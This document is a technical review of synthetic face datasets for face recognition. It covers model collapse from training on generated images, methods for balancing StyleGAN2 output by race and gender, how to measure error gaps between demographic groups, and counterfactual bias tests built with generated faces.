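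*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) argues that most methods add varied images but give the model no direct guidance about which parts of the picture matter. The model may then learn the artefacts instead, and accuracy stops rising as the dataset grows. A simple check for any mixed dataset is to report accuracy separately for real and generated images, by class and by group. If the model does well on a rare combination only when the image is generated, it has probably learned a shortcut.

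### Training the next generator on generated faces

Generated faces can also end up as training data for another generator. Farooq and colleagues deliberately trained their StyleGAN2 models of boys and girls on synthetic pictures. This can also happen by accident, because scraped collections now contain generated images. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found StyleGAN pictures in LAION-5B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion.

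"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" reports what happens when models are repeatedly trained on generated images, using StyleGAN2 and FFHQ among other models and datasets. One StyleGAN2 was trained on the photographs and used to generate a new training set, a second was trained from scratch on that set, and so on. Without truncation, FID rose and precision and recall fell with each generation. Faint cross-hatched patterns, possibly a trace of the StyleGAN2 design, became plainly visible after several generations.

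With truncation at 0.7, the images stayed convincing and precision rose, but recall fell faster than without truncation and FID still got worse. This is the more dangerous case for a dataset builder, because individual faces would still look good while the range of people narrowed.

The researchers use a bell curve to explain why. Suppose each generation estimates the mean and variance of its training data, then draws samples with the variance multiplied by 0.7. After five generations, the expected variance is 0.7⁵, or about 17% of the original. Even without this shrinkage, each estimate from a finite sample is slightly off, and the errors accumulate because later generations don't have access to the original data. The researchers proved that the variance eventually goes to zero here too, although larger samples slow the decline.

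Rare groups are likely to be affected first. A generator trained on truncated faces would start from the reduced share of Black faces that Pries and colleagues measured, and truncating its output would probably reduce that share further.

*Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) shows that bias in how a model estimates its parameters speeds up the decline, and that correcting the bias slows it. A familiar example of a biased estimate is the variance formula that divides by the sample size n instead of n − 1. With 100 samples, the result is 1% too low on average, a small error that compounds if each generation repeats it.

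### How real photographs limit the decline

Researchers disagree about how much real data is needed to keep quality and diversity from falling over successive generations of models. Alemohammad and colleagues found that adding the same photographs to every generation's training data slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, while adding enough fresh photographs each time did.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) summarises several more optimistic replies to earlier work, which found that keeping the original photographs can stop models from getting worse without limit. New photographs are not necessary in every generation if the training set also keeps the generated images from all earlier generations and grows steadily. Quality then settles at a level no better than the first generation's. The paper also proposes a training method meant to prevent even this limited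 loss of quality.

Keeping all the images from earlier generations makes each round of training take more computation. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) tested less demanding options on CelebA faces over five generations. Mixing 70% generated images with 30% new photographs only partly reduced the damage. Filtering the accumulated images gave a lower FID than other methods with a fixed amount of training, with comparable precision and recall.

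These experiments use several more rounds of generation and training than most dataset builders will. Generating one set of faces from the released FFHQ model and training a classifier on it is a single round, and the accuracy lost there comes from the ordinary distribution gap between generated and real faces. The results matter for anyone who plans to train a new generator on a dataset such as SFace or SFHQ, and the safest course is to train it on the original photographs.

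### Training the next labeller on its own labels

A similar loop can form around labels. A builder uses a classifier to label generated faces, trains a better classifier on them, and uses that one to label the next dataset. Image quality scores would not reveal a problem with the labels, since the images themselves may be good.

Errors can grow when each classifier is trained on the previous one's tags. In the earlier example of a rare group, a classifier tagged 4% of the faces although the true share was 1.2%. If the next classifier treated those tags as correct and made new mistakes at the same rates, it would tag 0.04 × 0.88 + 0.96 × 0.03, or 6.4%. The one after that would tag 8.4%, and the share would eventually settle at 20%, with almost all of the tags wrong.

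*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) identifies two conditions that keep such a loop stable. The first is calibration, which here means that a model reproduces the proportions of its training data instead of exaggerating them. In the example, a calibrated classifier would keep tagging 4%, which is still more than three times the true share. The second is a supply of new labels from people. If people correctly labelled half of the training images in each round, the tagged share would settle at about 6% instead of 20%. It is therefore worth collecting new human labels for each version of a dataset.

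Unequal treatment of groups can also grow before overall scores get worse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were trained repeatedly on generated biographies, differences between demographic groups widened even while general language scores held steady or improved. The effect was strongest when each model learned from its own output. Nobody has shown that the same happens in face models, but the finding is a reason to measure errors by group after every round of training, even when overall accuracy and FID look fine.

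## Balancing the images and checking errors by group

A generator that rarely produces faces from certain groups can still supply a dataset with equal numbers from each group, and researchers have found several quick ways to balance the counts. Results are mixed on whether a model trained on balanced faces is equally accurate for every group.

### Generating and discarding

The obvious way to balance a dataset is rejection sampling: generating faces at random, classifying each one and discarding those from groups that already have enough. This is slow when the model rarely generates faces from a group. For *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2*, Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023) generated 10,000 faces with the FFHQ model. A race classifier labelled more than 6,500 of them white, 171 Black and 26 Indian. At that rate, finding 1,000 Indian faces would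 require generating about 385,000 images.

In their timings, finding 1,000 white faces took 21 minutes, 1,000 Black faces 14 hours and 1,000 Indian faces 12.5 hours. The 12.5-hour figure is inconsistent with the 385,000 images given for the Indian group, which would take more than three days to generate at the same speed. Even at 12.5 hours per 1,000 faces, rejection sampling is impractical for a dataset with tens of thousands of people per group.

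### Sampling from a model of each group

A faster approach is to learn which latent codes produce each group and sample from those. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) describes one such method, known as FairGen:

1. Edit random codes along attribute directions so that they should produce a chosen combination, such as women with glasses.
2. Generate a face from each edited code and keep only the codes whose faces a classifier assigns to that combination, which removes the failed edits.
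3. Fit a Gaussian mixture model, a distribution made by adding several bell curves together, to the codes that remain.
4. Repeat for every combination, then draw the same number of new codes from each mixture.

Once the mixtures exist, a builder can generate any number of faces from a rare combination without discarding most of the output. But each combination needs its own mixture, so six racial groups, two genders and four age groups would require 48 mixtures.

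### Shifting style channels

FairStyle, Karakas and colleagues' method, changes the generator instead of the codes. StyleGAN2 computes styles from w as a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is a style channel, and some channels control a single visible property.

To find the channel for glasses, the researchers took 128 random faces and changed one channel at a time, generating each face once with the channel's value raised by 10 and once with it lowered by 10. They chose the channel that changed a glasses classifier's score the most on average.

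Next, they added the same number, b, to that channel in every face. The number starts at zero. The program generates 128 faces, counts how many the classifier labels as wearing glasses, and measures the distance from an even split with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / u_i)

Here p_i is the share of group i and u_i is its share in a balanced set. If 20% of faces wear glasses, the result is 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. An even split gives zero. The program adjusts b to lower this number and repeats the process, which takes about two minutes for one attribute.

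A fixed shift cannot break a link between two attributes. If every face gets the same push towards glasses, men will still be likelier than women to wear them. For pairs of attributes, the push on one channel therefore depends on the face's value in the other:

b₁ = x₂ · (s₂ − mean₂) / sd₂ + y₂

If s₂ is the gender channel, x₂ can make glasses more common among faces on the female side and less common among those on the male side, while y₂ shifts all faces equally. The program learns both numbers, and a matching pair for the other channel, in about four minutes.

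This lowered the KL divergence for gender and glasses together from 0.2495 to 0.0002, which puts each of the four combinations within about half a percentage point of 25%. Age and gender were harder to balance. Their KL divergence fell from 0.2794 to 0.0257, so the combinations were still typically about six percentage points from 25%.

Karakas and colleagues had no ready-made classifier for race, so they used CLIP, which labelled a face Black if the image matched a text prompt for a Black person better than a prompt for the opposite. They balanced each group against everyone else. One adjusted generator produced 50% Black faces and another produced 50% Asian faces, but neither produced several groups in equal numbers.

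A fixed shift may also produce many ambiguous faces. The KL divergence before the adjustment, 0.603, implies that CLIP labelled only about 2% of the faces Black. If the scores follow a bell curve, a uniform shift that brings this to 50% puts the average face exactly on the boundary between the two labels. The counts would be even, but viewers might disagree about many faces on both sides. The problem is probably smaller for glasses, which people either wear or don't.

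The balance appears near-perfect partly because the researchers used the same kind of classifier to guide the adjustment and to measure the result. They acknowledge that biased classifiers can distort the process, especially for race. Image quality changed little by their measure, with FID rising from 14.11 to 14.72 on 10,000 images.

### Searching outward from one face

Jain and colleagues wanted large numbers of new people from each group without training anything or using real photographs. Their program searches the latent codes outward from a single example:

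1. Draw random codes until a race classifier assigns one of the faces to the target group. Put that code in a queue.
2. Take the next code from the queue, generate its face and classify it. If the face is not in the target group, drop the code.
3. If it is, save the code and make several altered copies by adding a small random number to every entry.
4. Put a copy in the queue only if it is farther from the starting code than the code it came from. This keeps the search from circling back.
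5. Stop when the queue is empty or the search reaches a set limit, then start again from a new random face.

The search is quick because the neighbours of an Indian face usually look Indian too. It found 1,000 Indian faces in 31 minutes and 1,000 Black faces in 17. Jain and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 200 times, but their timings give 24 times for Indian faces and 49 times for Black faces.

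The search works in both z and w, and in w the program has a separate code for each of the 18 layers. Searching in w gives more variety than searching in z, but the images are less clean. The search in w also sometimes leaves the region where the generator produces faces, so the program runs a face detector there. After about 500 steps from one starting face in w, the new people began to look alike, so the search needs a limit.

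The largest dataset has 50,000 invented people in each of six groups and 45 images of each person, for a total of 13.5 million images. The researchers produced the extra images of each person with the pose, lighting and expression edits of Colbois and colleagues, leaving out extreme poses. The datasets take up about 33 terabytes in total, so the researchers published the code for generating the images instead of the images.

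### What rebalancing cannot add

These methods change how often the generator produces each kind of face, but they do not teach it anything new. If 1.8% of FFHQ's photographs show Indian people, as Pries and colleagues estimated, the generator learned Indian faces from about 1,300 pictures. Even 50,000 synthetic Indian faces would be variations on what it learned from those pictures.

Jain and colleagues argue that the invented people are still distinct. They compared every pair using a face recognition model and found that very few were similar enough to count as the same person. But 300,000 people form about 45 billion pairs, so a very small share could still mean tens of thousands of lookalike pairs. The search gets no feedback about identity, and neighbouring codes are the most likely to produce the same face.

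The generator may also be unable to produce so many distinct people from a rare group. *Zero-Shot Demographically Unbiased Image Generation From an Existing Biased StyleGAN* (Jain, Dholakia and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, cites an estimate that StyleGAN models can produce about 1.43 million distinct people. If 1% of these were Indian, the share Pries and colleagues found in random samples, there would be about 14,000, not 50,000. The real number could be higher, because distinct people need not follow the same proportions as random samples.

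The 2024 version acknowledges that rare groups will probably have less variety than common ones, and that combining attributes makes this worse. It extended the search to combinations of race, gender and age, such as Black women, but found very few Middle Eastern women, and most of the faces in its Middle Eastern set are male. Jain and colleagues suggest that either the generator never learned such faces or the classifier does not recognise them, but their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. A dataset with equal numbers of images per group can therefore be less diverse than those numbers suggest.

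The classifier also assigns faces to groups. Jain and colleagues assume it is perfect, and argue that occasional mistakes matter little because the search soon stops when the classifier rejects the neighbours of a mislabelled face. That holds for random mistakes, but if the classifier consistently mislabels a certain kind of face, it accepts the neighbours too and the search keeps collecting them.

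Wrong rejections also do harm, particularly when each face must pass several classifiers. If three classifiers each independently reject one correct face in ten, only about 73% of the correct faces remain, and the search stops exploring the areas around the rejected ones.

Equal numbers of images per group do not guarantee equal image quality. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports a test called FairBench, which samples evenly from every combination of race, gender and age labels. Generative models differed substantially between groups in how well they preserved a person's identity, in line with the skew of existing datasets. If a generator changes the identity of Black faces more than white ones when it varies the pose, the identity labels for Black faces will be less accurate even in a balanced dataset.

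### Measuring differences between groups

To find out whether balanced training helps, most researchers test models on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a collection of real photographs. It has separate tests for four groups, labeled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Each test has 6,000 pairs of images, and in half of the pairs both images show the same person.

Researchers then summarise the four error rates. The simplest way is to report the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest rates. Some report the standard deviation across groups. Others report the skewed error ratio, which is the highest rate divided by the lowest and equals 1 when all groups have the same rate.

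RFW scores can hide differences in accuracy between men and women. *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data* (2023) estimates that RFW has about 3.2 masculine-looking faces for every feminine-looking one. A model's score on the African test therefore depends mostly on how well it recognises Black men, and large errors on Black women could go unnoticed. In BUPT-BalancedFace, a training set with 7,000 real people from each of the same four groups, the estimated ratio is about 2.2 to one.

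### What generated datasets inherit

The most detailed study of bias in models trained on unbalanced generated faces is *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2024), which examined three datasets and the models trained on them. Only SFace was generated by a StyleGAN2 model (StyleGAN2-ADA trained on CASIA-WebFace). The other two, SynFace and USynthFace, use DiscoFaceGAN trained on FFHQ, so their results are weaker evidence about StyleGAN2.

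To label the faces, Huber and colleagues relied on four predictors:

| Attribute | Predictor | Performance on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (two labels) | VGG-16 network, fine-tuned on IMDb-Wiki | 88.50% correct on Balanced Faces in the Wild |
| Race (four labels) | Classifier on face recognition embeddings | 90.91% correct on 1,300 images from BUPT-BalancedFace |
| Age (eight groups) | Classifier on face recognition embeddings | 60.51% correct on Adience |
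| Head pose | Hopenet | Average error of 8.26 degrees on AFLW |

The race predictor's score may overstate how well it works for this use, because the predictor was trained on other photographs from the same collection. The age predictor is wrong on two faces in five, although many of its errors are probably off by only one age group.

SFace reproduced the racial mix of its training photographs almost exactly. The predictor labelled 80.45% of CASIA-WebFace and 80.20% of SFace white, and no other group's share differed by more than one percentage point. Huber and colleagues also report that SFace is more male than CASIA-WebFace, but the male and female shares they give for SFace add up to 106%, so the size of the change is unclear.

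The two DiscoFaceGAN sets contained very few older people. The predictor classified 4.03% of FFHQ's faces as aged 60 or over, but only 0.57% of USynthFace's and 0.19% of SynFace's.

### Gender and race within one identity

Huber and colleagues also measured whether images of one invented person keep the same predicted gender and race. They sampled 1% of identities at random, found the share of each identity's images that had its most common label, and averaged these shares. If 45 of a person's 50 images are labelled female, that person scores 0.90.

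| Dataset | Gender | Race | Age | Head pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (photographs) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| SFace | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| SynFace | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| USynthFace | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

High consistency is desirable for gender and race. For age and pose, lower consistency may be better because the images of each person vary more.

The photographs score below 1 even though a person's gender rarely differs between pictures, so some of the inconsistency comes from the predictors. SFace is nearly as consistent as the photographs, but its identity labels could still be poor, since images of several different white men would also agree on race and gender. In a set that is 80% white, randomly shuffling the images among identities would still give a race score of about 0.80.

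In SynFace, nearly three in ten images have a gender label that differs from the most common one for their identity. Huber and colleagues suggest that identity mixup causes this, because it blends two people without requiring that they share a gender or race.

### An error ratio that improves as the errors get worse

Huber and colleagues tested a model trained on each dataset and one trained on CASIA-WebFace. The table shows error rates, in per cent, calculated from their RFW accuracy figures.

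| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Error ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 14.48 | 15.73 | 7.48 | 11.97 | 2.10 | 8.25 |
| SFace | 19.83 | 19.07 | 9.85 | 15.68 | 2.01 | 9.98 |
| SynFace | 40.25 | 32.80 | 29.95 | 34.00 | 1.34 | 10.30 |
| USynthFace | 39.75 | 32.33 | 27.60 | 30.87 | 1.44 | 12.15 |

By error ratio, the model trained on photographs is the least fair of the four. Its error rate is 15.73% on Asian pairs and 7.48% on Caucasian pairs, a ratio of 2.10. SynFace's error rate is 40.25% on African pairs and 29.95% on Caucasian pairs, a ratio of 1.34.

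The model trained on SynFace makes more mistakes on every group than the model trained on photographs, and the gap between the groups with the fewest and most mistakes is wider. Out of 6,000 pairs per group, the model trained on photographs gets 944 Asian pairs and 449 Caucasian pairs wrong, a difference of 495. The model trained on SynFace gets 2,415 African pairs and 1,797 Caucasian pairs wrong, a difference of 618.

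The ratio improves because the smaller error rate has grown proportionally more than the larger one. A model that guessed at random would get half the pairs wrong in every group and have a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio is therefore a misleading way to compare models that differ greatly in overall accuracy, as models trained on photographs and on generated faces often do.

The ratio is just as misleading when Huber and colleagues compare LFW with CALFW, a version of LFW with larger age differences. The model trained on photographs has error rates of 0.62% on LFW and 6.78% on CALFW, a ratio of 10.94. SynFace has error rates of 8.23% and 24.82%, a ratio of 3.02. SynFace's lower ratio suggests that it handles ageing better, but its accuracy falls by 16.6 percentage points from LFW to CALFW, compared with 6.2 for the other model.

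The gap between racial groups does not always widen. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, another set of photographs, it was 8.13 points for the model trained on photographs and 6.68 for SynFace. Huber and colleagues suggest that mixing races within an identity might discourage a network from relying on race. The smaller gap could also come from SynFace's error rate, which was at least 14 points higher for every group, because error rates have less room to differ between groups when a model is closer to guessing. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

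The SFace result is the most relevant to StyleGAN2. The model trained on SFace has higher error than the model trained on photographs for all four groups, and the gap is larger for African faces (5.4 points) than for Caucasian ones (2.4 points). The SFace model's training also included knowledge transfer from a model trained on photographs, so some of the similarity between the two error patterns may come from that transfer rather than from the generated faces.

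### When balancing narrows the gap

None of those three datasets was balanced by race. The clearest test of balancing comes from *VariFace* (Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues, 2024), which uses diffusion models trained on CASIA-WebFace. It first labelled the photographs by race and gender with CLIP, then replaced each label with the most common one among the 50 photographs with the most similar face recognition embeddings. CASIA-WebFace has about 47 pictures per person, so the new label often comes from photographs of the same person. This can correct an occasional mistake, but not one that CLIP makes on most of someone's pictures.

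With these labels, they trained a generator that takes race and gender as inputs, and asked it for equal numbers of people in each combination. They also steered each batch towards variety with the Vendi score, which roughly counts how many different faces the batch contains. It is calculated from the eigenvalues λ of a table of similarities between the faces, scaled to add up to 1:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i · ln λ_i)

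The score ranges from 1 for four identical faces, which give one eigenvalue of 1, to 4 for four entirely dissimilar faces, which give four eigenvalues of ¼. Yeung and colleagues then discarded faces whose corrected label did not match the request, and used a second generator to make varied images of each remaining person.

They also built an otherwise identical version without race and gender control, which isolates the effect of balancing. The table gives accuracy on RFW in per cent, with about 500,000 training images in each case.

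| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 88.22 | 86.97 | 94.48 | 89.78 | 7.51 |
| VariFace, no race or gender control | 86.50 | 83.65 | 93.55 | 89.12 | 9.90 |
| VariFace, balanced | 88.95 | 87.33 | 92.95 | 89.88 | 5.62 |

Balancing raised accuracy by 3.7 points on Asian faces and 2.5 points on African faces, but lowered it by 0.6 points on Caucasian faces. Average accuracy on the five standard tests was about 94.1% with or without balancing, so those tests would not have revealed these changes.

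Balanced VariFace narrowed the gap between groups by 1.89 points compared with the photographs in CASIA-WebFace, but 1.53 of those points came from worse results on Caucasian faces. The other groups gained between 0.1 and 0.7 points, less than the margin of error of about 0.8 on each score with 6,000 pairs per group. A much larger VariFace set, with six million images, beat CASIA-WebFace on all four groups and reduced the gap to 4.1 points.

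### Training on the balanced StyleGAN2 faces

Jain and colleagues trained recognition models on their balanced StyleGAN2 faces, then fine-tuned the models on photographs. Their results therefore show whether pretraining on generated faces helps, but not whether those faces can replace photographs.

The largest gains came when ElasticFace, one of three training methods tested, was used with VGGFace2 photographs. A first stage of training on 15,000 generated people per group raised RFW accuracy from 70.92% to 77.08% on African faces, from 71.32% to 76.23% on Asian faces, from 74.97% to 81.10% on Indian faces and from 77.78% to 84.62% on Caucasian faces.

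The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened from 6.9 to 8.4 points because Caucasian faces gained the most and Asian faces the least. Jain and colleagues report a smaller gap, 7.5 points, because they compare only Caucasian and African faces. Every group improved, but the gap and the error ratio both got worse, which is the reverse of the SynFace case.

They conclude that balanced pre-training improves accuracy and reduces bias, but their tables support only the claim about accuracy, and not in every case. For VGGFace2 and BUPT-BalancedFace, they published 24 comparisons between a model pre-trained on the generated images and one that was not. With pre-training, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed in 11 comparisons and widened in 13. It narrowed in seven of the twelve comparisons with VGGFace2 and in four of the twelve with BUPT-BalancedFace,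 which is already balanced by race.

The models trained only on photographs were also surprisingly weak. Jain and colleagues' ArcFace model, trained on the 3.3 million photographs of VGGFace2, scored between 73.8% and 82.5% on the four groups, while Huber and colleagues' model, trained on half a million photographs, scored between 84.3% and 92.5%. The ArcFace model also did worse on LFW (81.95%) than on CALFW (90.45%), although LFW is normally the easier test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding a first training stage of any kind, which could make up for poor training, rather than from balancing the images. Jain and colleagues did not test this with an unbalanced generated set.

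The 2024 version added tests on gender and race classification, where the gains over using photographs alone were small. In one gender classification test, the gap between men and women narrowed, but the gap between racial groups widened slightly.

### Balancing with text prompts

Idiap built its FairFaceGen dataset with two text-to-image diffusion models, which can be asked for faces from each demographic group. In *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues (2025) combined seven age groups, four races and two genders into 56 descriptions. They generated 200 faces for each description, or 11,200 per model, then used other generators to produce up to 41 images of each person.

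The table shows RFW accuracy for models trained on photographs, on DCFace (a diffusion-generated set not balanced by race), and on the balanced set that gave higher accuracy, which was made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and has 24 images per person.

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | 87.40 | 85.07 | 92.13 | 87.60 | 88.05 | 7.06 |
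| DCFace | 73.33 | 79.38 | 86.22 | 82.00 | 80.23 | 12.89 |
| FairFaceGen, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 78.17 | 78.45 | 81.42 | 77.73 | 78.94 | 3.69 |

The accuracy gap between groups is about half as large with the balanced set as with the photographs, but accuracy is lower for every group, by between 6.6 and 10.7 points. Compared with DCFace, which has a similar average accuracy, the balanced set raises accuracy on African faces by 4.8 points and lowers it on the other groups. The two sets differ in more than balancing, so the gain can't be attributed to balancing alone.

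The prompts covered White, Black, East Asian and Hispanic people but not Indian people, whom RFW tests. In the same study, accuracy on Indian faces was the second highest of any group with every real dataset and every synthetic one except FairFaceGen. With FairFaceGen, it was the lowest in four of the eight versions tested, including the one in the table. A dataset balanced across four groups can leave a fifth group worse off relative to the others, and a test limited to those four would not reveal it.

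### When balancing does not help

Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, found much less benefit. They started with three generated datasets of about 10,000 people each and labelled them with a race classifier. The set made with a GAN trained on FFHQ had 6,218 Caucasian identities and 141 African ones. They reduced each dataset to 5,000 people, 1,250 per group, and used the original generators to make the missing identities, so more than 1,100 of the African identities in the GAN set were new.

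They then combined each balanced set with 5,000 real people, also balanced by race. In nearly all the combined tests, fairness stayed the same or got worse, even compared with models trained on unbalanced photographs. The real half had no skew for the generated half to correct, which may partly explain the result. The generators had also learned little about the rare groups, so the extra identities may not have added much variety.

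Borsukiewicz and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that generated data inherits limited bias and gives builders unusual control over it. VariFace supports the point about control, but its generator was trained on half a million varied photographs labeled by race. A builder who rebalances images from the released FFHQ model is limited to what that model learned from FFHQ, and the experiments on sets rebalanced this way have not reliably produced smaller gaps between groups.

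### Checking a trained model

Both the ratio and the gap can mislead, so a builder should first compare each group's error rate with the same group's rate under a model trained on photographs and tested in the same way. Scores from different studies are not interchangeable, since the three studies that trained on CASIA-WebFace report between 85.5% and 88.2% for African faces on the same test.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake that have different consequences. Atzori and colleagues describe a standard called equalized odds, which asks for equal rates of false matches and of missed matches across groups. Suppose a test has 1,000 mated and 1,000 non-mated pairs for each of two groups:

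| | Mated pairs rejected | Non-mated pairs accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 150 | 50 | 90% |
| Group B | 50 | 150 | 90% |

The accuracies are equal, so the gap is zero and the error ratio is 1. But at a passport gate, genuine travellers from group A would be stopped three times as often as those from group B, and impostors would pass as members of group B three times as often. If police used the same system to search for suspects, innocent people in group B would face three times the risk of a false match.

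These rates need to be measured at the threshold the system will use, with the same threshold for everyone. In the FairFaceGen study, going from 16 to 24 images per person raised average RFW accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9%. On IJB-B, a harder set of photographs, the same change cut the share of true matches accepted from 64.9% to 19.6% at a threshold that allowed one false match per 10,000 comparisons of different people. Someone choosing between the two models by RFW accuracy would have picked the one that rejected most true matches at that threshold.

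## Using generated faces as a test set

Researchers who train recognition systems entirely on generated faces still usually test them on photographs of real people. Generated test sets could remove the need for those photographs, and laboratories could share the generated sets more freely. Such sets would also suit the border-control tests for which Zhang and colleagues turned to StyleGAN2.

The other advantage is that a tester can change one property of a generated face, keep the rest the same, and see whether the system's output changes. Photographs rarely allow this, because people who differ in one respect usually differ in others.

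### Hair length or skin tone

The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB) contains portraits of members of six African and Scandinavian parliaments. In 2017, three commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on its dark-skinned women than on any other group. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) points out that almost none of the light-skinned women in PPB have short hair. A classifier that tends to mistake short-haired women for men would therefore appear to be biased by skin tone.

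To separate the two causes, the researchers built a matched test with a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ. People rated 5,000 random faces for skin tone, hair length, gender and other properties, and the researchers fitted a direction in the model's latent space, w, for each property. They used human ratings because a classifier's biases would have affected the directions. They then moved each starting code to the point where the boundaries for skin tone, hair length and gender meet, and from there to eight points, one for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female. A thousand starting codes gave 8,000 images, which the researchers call transects.

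Annotators then rated every image, and the gender they perceived, not the intended one, became the correct answer. The project collected 520,000 ratings at 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200. Removing fake-looking and ambiguous faces, and then children, left 5,335 images.

The researchers trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace. On their replica of PPB, both did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the matched faces, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired women than on long-haired ones, but skin tone had no consistent effect. A logistic regression gave the same picture. It models the chance p that a classifier is wrong about a face as

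log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_j x_j

where each x_j is 1 if the face has a given property and 0 if not, and β_j measures how much that property raises the odds of an error when the others stay the same. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had sizeable coefficients, and skin colour had a negligible one.

The PPB results suggest adding dark-skinned women to the training set, while the matched-face results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children and teenagers.

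The experiment covered only two classifiers, both trained by the researchers, so it does not show that the commercial systems are unbiased. (All four researchers had Amazon affiliations, and Amazon sells face analysis software.) It also addresses a narrower question than PPB does. If dark-skinned women more often wear their hair short, a classifier that relies on hair will misclassify them more often, even if skin tone itself has no effect. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports the same problem with edited celebrity photographs. A classifier can give the same answer when an edit changes a person's gender and still have unequal error rates for men and women, if it relies on a third property that correlates with gender. To find out which groups a system misclassifies most often, a tester still needs photographs of the people it will be used on.

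### Testing face recognition the same way

Extending the method to recognition is harder, because the test needs a correct answer to whether two invented faces are the same person. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, left that decision to people. Their generator was EG3D, a relative of StyleGAN2 that controls the camera angle directly. The design runs as follows:

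1. Sample 1,000 random faces. One annotator kept 300 that stayed realistic when edited, and a program chose the 100 most varied in facial shape.
2. Move each code along race and gender directions to get six versions: a man and a woman who look white, Black and East Asian. This gives 600 intended people.
3. Vary each person in the same way: five head angles from −30 to 30 degrees, four lighting directions, five ages and five expressions. With duplicates removed, that is 17 images each.
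4. Erase everything except the head.
5. Form 12,000 pairs meant to show one person and 36,000 meant to show two people of the same race and gender.
6. Ask nine people whether each pair shows the same person, on a five-point scale. Drop the two highest and two lowest answers and average the other five. The pair counts as one person if the average falls on the "same" side of a fixed cut-off.

Step 6 matters because sets such as Syn-Multi-PIE contain labelling faults. If an edit turns somebody into a different person, a system is right to reject the pair, but scoring it against the intended label would count the rejection as an error. The annotators disagreed with the intended label for a significant number of pairs.

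Liang and colleagues tested three research models, one trained with the SphereFace method and two with ArcFace, each on a different photo collection. All three made the fewest errors on white faces. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men. When the head turned, one ArcFace model did markedly worse on Black women. Changes in pose and expression reduced accuracy more than changes in age and lighting.

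The claim that race caused these differences depends on the faces being equally hard to match in every group. A generator trained on few Black faces may make them look more alike, which would raise the false match rate for any model. The annotators' answers look similar for all six groups, which is somewhat reassuring. But people tend to be better at telling apart faces from their own group, and the researchers could not ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world.

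### When an edit changes something else

A causal test fails if the edit changes more than the intended attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues found two such cases in their own images. Lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, which may be why long hair did not seem to make the classifiers misclassify men. Editing a dark-skinned man to look like a woman tended to add earrings.

The earrings are the more serious problem. The study found no skin-tone effect, but the earrings may have hidden one by helping the classifier recognise dark-skinned women as women. The researchers noticed them only after collecting the ratings, so the regression could not control for them.

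Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that their method doesn't need perfect edits. They first remove the other attributes from each direction by projection. People then rate every image for every listed attribute, and the regression corrects for any that still changed. Once somebody spots a new side effect, annotators can rate it and the next version can remove it. This is a good answer for the listed attributes, but for others they say only that testers must keep looking. Liang and colleagues also concede that their edits can alter other attributes. They checked one possible confounder, hairstyle, by removing the hair from the images, and got similar results.

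*CounterFace* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2026), a newer test set, gives an idea of how often edits have side effects. The researchers edited generated faces with a diffusion method and with StyleCLIP, which moves StyleGAN2 codes according to a text description. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, checked each pair for 20 attributes. The intended edit succeeded without visible distortion in 26,733 pairs, but only 11,821 of those (44%) left the other attributes unchanged. When the researchers added the other 56% back, all six recognition systems rejected more pairs in most categories. The increase was small for hair colour and large for beards and face coverings. In a test that keeps such pairs, some of the errors attributed to beards therefore come from other changes in the picture.

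On the stricter set, with sunglasses added, Amazon's Rekognition failed to match 24% of East Asian men and 29% of East Asian women, but at most 4% in any of the other six groups. Each rate is based on 75 pairs, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. The automatic checks are also weaker than the headline figure of 84% agreement suggests, because it counts a pair as correct if at least one human annotator agreed with the software. By majority vote, agreement on the accepted pairs was 63%.

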